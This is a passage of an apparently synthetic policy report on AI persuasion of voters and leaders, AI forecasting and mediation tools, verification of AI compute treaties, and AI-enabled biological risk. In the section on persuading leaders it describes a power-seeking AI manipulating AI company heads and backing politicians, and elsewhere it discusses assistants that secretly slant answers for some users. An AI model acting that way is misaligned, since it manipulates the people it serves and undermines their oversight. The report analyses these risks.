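The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, against 16% on average. But lying does not seem to make a model more persuasive, because when the researchers told one model to invent information, its accuracy fell and its persuasiveness did not rise. An honest chatbot might therefore persuade just as well, provided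 its developer checks the facts. Audiences probably won't do the checking, because participants in the 2026 experiments could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims.

Small models can also become persuasive. In one study, researchers trained a second model to predict which of 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose the replies of a small open model. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Since a model of that size can run on a laptop, access to persuasive skill may stay fairly equal. Access to an audience is much less equal, because few organisations can get millions of people to listen.

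Changing opinions is also different from getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI promoted eight real British petitions. Conversations with the AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised. A campaign may therefore gain more by using AI to mobilise its supporters than to convert its opponents. This fits Kokotajlo's expectation that movements would use the tools on their own members, although signing a petition takes much less commitment than joining a movement.

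### Elections and the problem of attention

Participants in all these experiments were paid, but voters can ignore a message, and nearly all do. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million voters it considered undecided. Just over 10,000 of them (about 0.9%) replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

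Vendors report somewhat better results. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, quotes a partner at one texting firm as saying that 5 to 10% of recipients reply and some people talk to the firm's agent for hours. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin assistant, worked on 10 campaigns in 2025 and had signed up roughly 50 by July 2026. These figures show that campaigns are willing to buy the tools, but they don't measure the effect on votes.

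A simple calculation shows how much reach matters. If *N* people have a conversation, a share *s* of them switch sides, and a share *d* of those switches last until election day, the margin changes by

2 × *N* × *s* × *d*

The factor of 2 is there because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. A generous guess for *s* is 4%. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, though a shift in attitude need not change any votes. If *d* is 40%, as in the one-month follow-up, 10,000 conversations change the margin by 320 votes. *What was turnout in the Wisconsin Supreme Court election?* (USA TODAY Network, 2026) reports that Taylor won by 20 points with about 1.5 million ballots cast. Her margin was therefore around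 300,000 votes.

If the same number of voters had instead split by half a point, or 7,500 votes, the campaign would need about 234,000 conversations to close that gap. Even if 10% of recipients replied, it would have to text 2.3 million people, more than the number who voted. This assumes the other side does nothing. If both campaigns use equally good chatbots on the same voters, much of the effect cancels out.

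People may also distrust an AI that contacts them, but the evidence is mixed. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them through a person or a chatbot, and reported a penalty for using AI. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested 1,601 Americans and found that labels made no difference to how persuasive the messages were. Both findings could be right if people resent being contacted by an AI but are still persuaded by its arguments once they read them. California and North Dakota require campaigns that use a virtual assistant to disclose this in its first message. Such rules might lead fewer people to reply without making those who do reply any harder to persuade.

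### Assistants that already have people's attention

Sceptics think AI persuasion will have small effects because it is hard to get people's attention. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues expect most people to go on consuming little political news, and expect AI to reinforce existing habits more than it changes them (*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, 2026). Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, but still concluded that chatbots probably posed no substantial threat at the time, because campaigns could not get enough people to talk to them (*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, 2025). The researchers expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots.

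The sceptics are probably right about texts and advertisements. Their argument applies less well to an AI assistant that people open every day for help with things like a tax form or a sick child. The assistant's owner doesn't need to win their attention, and can influence their political views through answers to questions that barely seem political. Repetition could also renew an effect before it fades, although nobody has tested this over months.

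Suppose that 40% of the voters in the election decided by half a point regularly use one assistant. The result would be reversed if 0.7% of those users switched sides and did not switch back. An outsider would find a shift that small very hard to detect in the voting figures.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that own AI assistants have another kind of power. If rival campaigns all rent the same few models, those companies can decide which positions the models will argue for, even if every campaign has equal access. Competition between assistants limits this power somewhat, as do journalists, who can put the same question to an assistant thousands of times and publish any slant they find. They would have more trouble catching an assistant that slants its answers only for certain users.

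Companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance, might be even more persuasive. The persuaders in the experiments were all strangers, and text messages from friends can be unusually effective. A companion could combine a friend's influence with an AI's supply of arguments. Some people have already become so attached to chatbots that they damaged their own lives, but they were probably unusually vulnerable, so their cases are weak evidence about everyone else. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, takes these cases as evidence that AI can manipulate humans in general, though it partly concedes that the people involved were unusually vulnerable.

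### Persuading a few people in charge

Mass opinion matters less when a handful of people make the decision. The head of an AI company can postpone a release, and a president can accept or refuse a treaty. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI seeking power would start with the heads of AI companies, who tend to expect AI to turn out well and are proud of what they have built. The AI could also support several ambitious politicians at once and drop those who failed. The essay's examples, dictators such as Lenin, show that political skill can sometimes win a person enormous power, but not that anyone can do it reliably.

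Commenters on the essay raised the good objection that evolution has shaped humans to influence one another, so AI may take much longer to surpass people at persuasion than at mathematics. Cult leaders also rely on status, fear and group pressure, which a text conversation cannot easily supply. The experiments do not resolve this, because they measured average effects on online volunteers and did not test any ministers or chief executives. AI's lead over human persuaders was a little smaller among people who already knew the issue well.

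A leader's AI adviser could have a large influence without being unusually eloquent. If it summarises the options before a meeting and leaves one out, the leader may never consider that option. One faction inside a company could also use AI as the kind of coach Kokotajlo describes, to prepare its case against colleagues who don't have that help. Some defences are fairly easy, such as asking a second model from a different company or having a person argue the other side. They work only if leaders use them even when time is short, which is when leaders will be most tempted to rely on a single adviser.

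### How much it matters in each world

In the sudden world, there is too little time for culture to change slowly, and superintelligence may arrive before the next election, so influence on a few leaders matters most. The fading of persuasion seen in the experiments would offer little protection, because a leader might act within hours of the conversation. A decision to skip a safety test or seize a rival's data centre could have effects that last long after the persuasion has worn off.

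In the broad-acceleration world, assistants would have several years to become people's usual source of advice. Governments would meanwhile have to deal with job losses and new concentrations of wealth, and entrenched camps would find it harder to agree on a response. The owners of the most popular assistants would be well placed to influence their own industry's rules.

If reasoning tools come first, a hidden slant in a popular tool could do more harm than in any other scenario. The same tools could also help people recognise manipulation, if someone other than the owner can check the tools.

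A long delay gives the slowest effects time to build up. Children could grow up with AI companions controlled by people with views of their own, and if an ideology keeps its followers for a generation, they might still be in power when superintelligence arrives. If the delay depends on a treaty, public support for the treaty has to last through several changes of government, and companies that want the delay to end could use their own products to campaign against it. But a decade is long enough for legislators to require independent audits of popular assistants, and for people to learn from experience which ones to distrust.

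## Tools for forecasting, reasoning and agreement

The language models that can persuade people could also help them predict events, check claims and reach agreements. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) introduces a series of essays on 19 tools for these purposes. Forethought thinks people are developing advanced AI with very little foresight, and that AI systems available soon could give them much more.

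One tool would return a probability as easily as a search engine returns a web page. Others would simulate the consequences of a decision, show how often a public figure has been right, or help a group find a deal everyone can accept. Forethought thinks such tools could come early because basic versions of many are already possible. They could have large effects partly because they would change incentives. In *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, Forethought expects that the best tools for checking claims would help mostly by making public figures mislead less, because they would know that somebody will check.

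There is now good evidence that these tools could come early, at least for forecasting, but much less evidence that they would have large effects, because the essays propose designs without testing them.

### How a reliability tracker would work

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a browser tool that rates public figures on their past statements. It would work in four steps:

1. Collect a person's past public statements.
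2. Pick out specific claims, date them and sort them into facts, predictions and promises.
3. Compare the facts with primary sources, the predictions with what happened and the promises with what the person did.
4. Combine the results into a rating for each kind of claim, and let users look up the individual judgements.

Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars. The high end may be too much for a single reader, but it is cheap per reader if thousands share the result.

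The ratings could easily mislead. Suppose one economist predicts 100 times that no recession will begin next month and is right 98 times. Another tries to predict when recessions will begin and is right six times out of ten. The first would get the better rating, although the second is far more useful. A fair tracker would have to compare each prediction with how likely other people thought the event was at the time.

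Vague claims are harder to rate. If a minister says that AI will "transform" hospitals soon, it is unclear what would count as the claim coming true. Forethought suggests averaging over the plausible interpretations, but a model would then set the weights, and a small bias in them could favour one political party across thousands of claims. People with bad ratings would also have a motive to discredit the tracker or start a rival one. Forethought therefore considers it essential that outsiders can audit the method.

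A scenario planner could mislead in a less obvious way, by repeating one model's error across many simulations. In Forethought's design, language models play the main actors, another model acts as "game master" and decides what their choices lead to, and the system repeats the exercise hundreds of times. If the game master overestimates the effect of economic sanctions, 80 settlements in 100 runs would look like an 80% chance of settlement, even though every run shares that error.

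There is some evidence of such biases. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders. All five tended to escalate conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. Those models are now old, but a planner that exaggerates the chance of war could do harm during a crisis.

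### How well AI predicts events

Researchers usually score probability forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average of

(*p* − *o*)²

over all the questions. Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. As *AIA Forecaster* (2025) explains, a perfect record scores 0, always answering 50% scores 0.25, and forecasters get the best expected score by giving their honest probabilities.

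Researchers usually compare AI forecasters with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems' scores on the institute's benchmark had become statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from forecasting platforms and prediction markets.

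The superforecasters last answered questions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with today's AI. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in making this objection, but the institute concedes that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

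A forecaster can also do well on the market questions just by copying the market price. In *The Copier Line* (2026), the pseudonymous Dominus reports that 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price they had been given, and that none reliably beat it. The superforecasters' median didn't reliably beat it either. Parity on these questions is therefore weak evidence of how well anyone would do without a market to consult.

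Live tournaments avoid the problem of the frozen baseline. On 5 September 2026 an AI won a Metaculus seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The questions included the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning AI, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. However, the people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

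Metaculus also runs a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025 and far too little to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

Earlier claims that AI had caught up with human forecasters deserved more suspicion than the newer results. Most relied on questions whose answers were already known, and *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's research, warns that a model can pick up those answers from its training data or web searches. The newer results don't have that flaw, and they show that AI roughly matches the best humans on questions that resolve within a few months.

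Lowering the cost of forecasts may matter more than further improving their accuracy. A forecast from superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A ministry that could once afford ten forecasts a year could now request a new one whenever a minister changes a plan.

### What a good Brier score leaves out

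A forecaster can have an excellent Brier score and still give bad strategic advice. Suppose the true chance of a war is 5%, and two forecasters agree on every question except this one, where one says 5% and the other says 1%. The second forecaster's expected score is worse by only 0.04², or 0.0016. Averaged over 100 questions, the difference is 0.000016, which is too small to notice. But preparations that cost $1 billion and would prevent a $50 billion loss are worth making if the chance of war is 5%, and not if it is 1%.

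Leaders also need answers to conditional questions, such as what would happen if they acted differently. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. In November 2026, experts thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

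Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead people about causes. For example, a forecaster might correctly predict that war is less likely if two governments sign a treaty. But this may be mainly because friendly governments sign more treaties, so a leader could be wrong to conclude that the treaty itself prevents war.

The time horizon is another limit. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were as good at telling which events would happen as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead. But many decisions about AI depend on events several years away. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic thinks people still forecast better than AI at that range, though capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this.

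Forecasting also improves quickly because predictions can be checked against events, but nobody has verified answers to questions like how to divide power after superintelligence arrives. For this reason, Forethought expects AI's strategic and philosophical judgement to lag behind its other skills, and recommends collecting expert ratings of arguments to train on. It thinks getting AI that can do strategic and philosophical reasoning even three to six months earlier could be a huge gain.

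### Helping people agree

Two sides can learn from a forecast what they stand to lose and still not know what deal to make. The best-known experiment on AI mediation is the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and presented the one it expected to have the broadest support. The members criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

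In 56% of cases, participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by people assigned to mediate, and the groups were less divided afterwards. That is a modest advantage, and the participants had little to lose by agreeing. Language models have improved a lot since then, and facilitation services such as Chord already exist.

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes AI delegates that bargain for each side. A neutral mediator would receive confidential information from both sides, search for a deal and reveal only the proposal. This would be most useful in negotiations over many issues at once, where people can't examine all the possible trades.

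Such a mediator can't make everyone honest. A seller who would accept 50 has a reason to tell the mediator 70, and economists have proved that no system can remove all such incentives without giving up some good deals. Forethought adds that high-stakes negotiations need better security than is possible today. These negotiations also need delegates that serve their clients' real interests rather than just please them.

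### Checking a limit on AI training

If two rival governments agree to limit the computing power used to train any AI, each will worry that the other is cheating. If neither can check, a government that keeps the agreement may be worse off than it would be with no agreement.

Nuclear treaties solved a similar problem with physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which was banned. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI will be dangerous. But a treaty could instead limit computing, which needs chips, buildings and electricity that inspectors can measure.

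In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to check compliance with such agreements. These rely on security features in AI chips, on separate devices attached to the chips, or on people. Many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced a serious attempt to defeat them.

**Counting the chips.** A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and track its sales. Chips sold before the treaty are harder to count, because owners would have to declare them and some would lie. But large numbers are difficult to hide. A cluster of 100,000 chips that use about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, needs about 140 megawatts, and satellite images and electricity records can reveal a site that size.

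**Locating chips** A trusted server sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer, using its secret key, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply comes back within one millisecond, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of the server. An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key. Nvidia has developed optional software based on such timing, but a treaty would need something that a hostile government could not disable.

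**Checking what they compute.** The developer would keep a log of each training run, with saved copies of the model at regular intervals, and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of the log so that nobody could alter it later. The inspectors would then pick parts of the run at random, repeat the calculations and compare the results. If a share *f* of the log is false and they repeat *m* parts, the chance of finding at least one false part is

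1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ

With 5% of the log false, repeating 60 parts gives a 95% chance.

A cheat could also leave a forbidden run out of the log. To catch this, inspectors would compare the logged work with what the chips could have done in that time. If the log accounts for 60% of a data centre's capacity but the electricity meter shows that the centre ran at full power, the owner would need to explain the difference.

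This stage probably needs years of work. Repeating a calculation on different chips can give slightly different results, so inspectors have to distinguish harmless variation from fraud, without learning trade or military secrets. Some modern training also consists largely of a model answering questions and learning from the results, which can look much like ordinary use.

**Inspecting the sites.** Inspectors visiting a data centre can use existing tools to count the machines and check that the seals on monitoring equipment are intact. If 1% of the declared chips are missing, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. But the inspectors must be free to choose which chips to check, and they cannot visit a site they don't know about.

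**Protecting whistleblowers.** A secret site still needs staff, who could report a violation. If 300 people know about it and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 95%. The real chance could be lower because employees' decisions are not independent. A dictatorship, for example, can frighten all of them at once. Automated research would weaken this check further by reducing the number of people who know. With only 30, the chance falls to 26%.

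AI might eventually do some of the inspecting. In Forethought's proposal, both sides would use an AI auditor that reads one side's confidential records, answers an agreed set of questions and then has its copies deleted. The auditor would also report whether it had seen enough, because the side being inspected could give it false records. Forethought considers this technically difficult, and both sides would also need proof that nobody had tampered with the auditor.

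Better algorithms slowly undermine any limit on chips. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years. The hidden site would then use about 16 megawatts instead of 140 and be much harder to spot. A long-lasting agreement would have to lower its limits over time or restrict research on algorithms, which is harder to check.

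Fujimoto and Benz also point out that private companies lead AI development, and that the technology may change before negotiators finish. Governments can at least begin with smaller steps, such as telling one another about military AI projects. These steps build some trust even before the technical checks are ready.

### Making promises and threats credible

Verification shows what a government has done, but not what it plans to do. A reliable lie detector could help reveal those plans, if leaders agreed to answer questions about them. Existing lie detectors are not nearly good enough. Suppose a test is right 90% of the time, and a government uses it on 1,000 officials, ten of whom are lying. It would catch nine liars and wrongly accuse 99 honest people. Even a perfect detector would miss the deception if a leader sent an envoy who believed the lie.

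An AI arbiter could make promises credible by enforcing them. Two companies might each deposit money with a third party and let an AI decide who had broken their contract. In Forethought's design, the AI would confirm the terms in advance, collect evidence, consider the dispute from several viewpoints and explain its ruling, and either side could pay for an appeal to humans. AI can already do simple versions of most of these tasks, but it is still bad at handling conflicting evidence about real events, and nobody can yet prove that an arbiter is neutral.

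A fine that might deter a company would hardly deter a government that expected to gain a decisive strategic advantage by cheating, because no deposit could be large enough. Arbiters are therefore more promising for smaller disputes within a treaty, such as whether a late shipment of chips counts as a violation.

The same technology can make threats credible. Suppose one country demands a concession worth 3 to it and threatens a cyberattack that would do 10 units of harm to its rival and 5 to itself. The rival can refuse, because the first country would then be worse off if it attacked. But if that country has visibly handed the decision to an AI that will attack unless the rival gives in, the rival does better to give in. Each side then has a reason to commit itself first, a problem Kokotajlo has called a commitment race. If both commit before either learns that the other has, the attack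 happens although neither wanted it.

A system that can release a deposit but cannot control weapons avoids most of this danger. But once the technology exists, a treaty might have to ban automated threats while allowing automated promises.

### Who benefits, and whether foresight causes conflict

The first buyers are not the people Forethought most wants to help. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) quotes an investor who says hedge funds and trading firms are particularly eager for Mantic's forecasts. Governments are also interested. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic has worked for the British government, and quotes a rival company's co-founder who worries that Russia or China may have better systems.

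The access gap in forecasting still looks narrow. A hobbyist beat four well-funded companies in the Metaculus Cup, and Astral Codex Ten puts general models like ChatGPT only about six months behind specialised systems. In a survey of bots from autumn 2025, even the best spent only about $1.40 per question. The gap could widen if spending a thousand times as much per question starts to produce much better answers, or if good forecasts come to depend on secret data, which intelligence agencies have and the public doesn't.

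Coordination tools carry a related risk, because they help any group that uses them. Companies could use confidential negotiation to fix prices, and conspirators could use it to plan a coup. Forethought still expects some versions to do more good than harm. It favours those that work in the open, such as transparent facilitation, but says it has not seen a convincing analysis of which are best.

Users may also trust the tools too much. A published record helps users judge a tool, but it covers only resolved questions. A tool with a hidden slant could answer 99 ordinary questions honestly and still slant its answer to the one that decides a treaty. A second opinion from a competing developer's system helps less if both systems learned from the same biased sources.

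Better foresight can also make war more or less likely. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational states go to war largely because they disagree about who would win or can't trust each other to keep a deal. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. If the first thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and the second puts its own chance at 60%, the first will not accept less than 60 and the second will not accept less than 50. Those minimums add up to 110, so no division satisfies both. If both trusted a forecast that gave the first state a 55% chance, their minimums would fall to 45 and 35, leaving 20 to bargain over.

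But suppose the forecast also shows that the first state's chance of winning will fall to 20% once its rival finishes a new AI system. The rival will then have no reason to leave the first state more than 30, while a war now is worth 45 to it, so an accurate forecast gives the first state a reason to attack. The rival could remove that reason by promising not to exploit its later strength, but only if the first state could check that the rival was keeping its promise.

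That is a good argument for developing verification alongside forecasting. Forethought also warns that tools for analysing public information could reveal military weaknesses and make conflict more likely. It would prefer to see them used to detect treaty violations and corporate lawbreaking.

### Where these tools matter most

In the sudden world, only tools built beforehand can help. AI forecasters already exist, and good forecasts might help a few leaders recognise an intelligence explosion some weeks earlier. Verification would help little unless a system was already in place, because governments could not register the world's chips and test new monitoring devices in a few months. A basic system that was ready could be extremely valuable, since it might allow a short pause that neither side would risk if it had to trust the other.

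In the broad-acceleration world, people have time to learn where the tools fail. Companies would adopt negotiation and arbitration tools to save money, but Forethought expects diplomats to adopt them more slowly. Public funding would therefore do the most good in diplomacy and monitoring, whose benefits are too widely shared to attract many investors.

The quality of reasoning tools matters most if they come first, because people would then rely on them to decide how to handle everything that follows, including whether to negotiate a slowdown.

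Verification is most valuable in a long delay that governments have negotiated, such as the one in *AI 2040: Plan A*, because without it each government would spend ten years guessing what its rivals were doing. If technical limits cause the delay instead, verification matters less at first, but it could become essential if those limits were overcome. By then, governments would have had a decade to build it.

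## Biotechnology as weapon, defence and medicine

A biological laboratory could be harder to find than a hidden data centre, because it may need only a few rooms, while inspectors can detect a data centre by the electricity it uses. A small group working in such a laboratory might someday cause as much harm as a state at war by releasing a contagious disease. The group would gain no power by doing so, because nobody can control where the disease spreads.

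Such a weapon therefore matters mainly because it affects whether civilisation survives. The danger also grows with each additional group that can make a disease. Threats of retaliation, which may have restrained Stalin, do little to deter people who want mass death or whom nobody can identify.

Attacks of this kind have been very rare. David Manheim, quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, says that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and that those who do seldom have the necessary expertise. Several specialists interviewed for the Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) pointed to the cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose chemical attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands. The cult had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed.

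Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that AI will supply the expertise that would-be attackers lack. Suppose a billion people use chatbots and one in a million of them, or 1,000 people, would kill on a huge scale if they could. If one in 10,000 of those 1,000 people has the skill, the expected number of capable attackers is 0.1. If AI raises the share to one in 100, the expected number is 10. These numbers are invented, but they show why the argument is mostly about how much AI helps people who know little biology.

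### What the laboratory trial found

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

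The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, as did five of the 76 without it, far fewer than expected.

| Completing the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What experts and superforecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

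With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Active Site, which ran the trial, acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have swung the main result. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

They therefore combined the data from all five tasks after the fact, and estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI hurt, to 2.62. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. So AI probably helped a little, and a very large effect is unlikely for these models and users.

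Results from computer-based tasks look more alarming. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that accuracy was about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so even the novices with AI got most answers wrong. The study also didn't test laboratory work.

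### Why later models may differ

The models often did better alone than with their users. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, human experts averaged 22% on a virology troubleshooting test, novices with AI scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored 55 to 61%. The novices therefore missed much of the information the models could have provided. A model that is better at drawing out what a user has done and identifying what went wrong could close some of that gap without any more knowledge of biology.

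The models' errors, as well as a lack of hands-on skill, held back participants in the laboratory trial. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* summarises an analysis of the participants' chats by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, which found that the models frequently gave wrong advice. This makes the trial less reassuring about the future, because progress in reducing models' errors has been much faster than progress in teaching manual skill through chat. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it showed them what to do.

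The trial by Hong and colleagues may overstate the danger in other ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and supplies, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and they did the tasks separately instead of running a whole project. But the participants were all novices, and AI may help trained people more because they can recognise a bad answer.

A co-author writing for METR (2026) notes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, so he proposes running such trials about every six months. No comparable trial of 2026 models has appeared. This trial is a good reason to lower estimates of the risk in mid-2025, as some experts did, but it's weak evidence about models released more than a year later.

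### What the developers conclude

In the meantime, the public depends largely on the companies' own judgements. Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare expertise needed to develop new ones.

Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, saying it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic training make biological weapons. It now treats several models as having reached the CB-1 threshold. This is a precaution, so it doesn't contradict the trial.

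In Anthropic's view, no Claude model has crossed CB-2, but the margin seems to be shrinking. In June 2026 Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than earlier ones, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic has also reworded the threshold, which used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. It now requires that a model be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, though the new wording seems harder to meet.

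Outsiders have been able to check little of this. SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* quotes SecureBio describing the review as the first of its kind. Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of this kind for the later Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, based on public evidence alone, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. It also finds that the decision may have rested on fewer than ten experts, and that one automated test gave the human participants an estimated two to ten times the model's resources. Both problems could make a model look less capable than it is.

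The safeguards include filters that block suspicious questions, as well as programmes that give vetted scientists fuller access. They hinder some useful research, because much of the knowledge that would help somebody make a weapon also helps others make a vaccine. They also work only on models that companies keep on their own servers. If open models lag behind the best closed ones in biology by about as much as AISI estimates for cyber tasks, the safeguards delay access to dangerous capabilities by less than a year.

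Autonomous AI agents are a more speculative worry. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that any AI agent has started a biological weapons project or obtained materials for one.

### Design tools and mirror life

Chatbots may let more people do existing biology. Biological design tools, which are models trained on genetic sequences or protein structures, could let skilled people make things that don't exist in nature. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models to write complete genomes, and 16 of the designs became working viruses that infect only bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Such viruses might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics. The two models were fairly small compared with chatbots, so limits on computing power would do little to control such tools.

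Mirror bacteria are a far more distant danger. Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves, and all known life uses the same form of each of its main building blocks. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants whose immune systems would fail to recognise them. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises the warning, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* adds that such bacteria might have no natural predators.

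Nobody can make one yet, and some scientists think it is more than ten years away even with heavy investment (Congressional Research Service, 2025). If AI made 60% of that work ten times faster, as in the example that introduced the timing formula, ten years of research would take 4.6 years. Deployment would add no delay, because one escaped organism could be enough.

The 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror life, asked for a moratorium on creating it. They believe nobody is now pursuing mirror bacteria. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, recommended starting with a code of conduct and promises from scientists and funders, then regulating the key technologies. The World Health Organization published guidance in February 2026 that accepts research on useful mirror molecules but opposes self-replicating organisms, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic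 bacteria that could threaten life* (2026). Scientists still disagree about where research should stop between those two points, and *Mirror Life* (2025) points to a debate in *Nature* over whether even the molecular research should continue.

An agreement is probably easier to reach here than for AI, since no company earns money from mirror bacteria and no army wants them. There is also a precedent in risky virus research, where an earlier voluntary pause led to federal oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*.

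### What defences cost and how soon they could work

Some defences make an attack harder, and others limit the damage from any outbreak, natural ones included. The costs below are rough.

| Defence | Cost | Readiness | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Staff time and some delayed or lost sales for suppliers | Works for known threats, less reliable for new designs | About a year for federally funded American buyers, longer for others |
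| Testing wastewater | A yearly bill for sampling and sequencing | Routine for known viruses, still developing for unknown ones | Months to extend existing programmes, years for wide coverage |
| Filtering air | Tens to hundreds of dollars per room | Ready | Weeks for portable filters, years for whole buildings |
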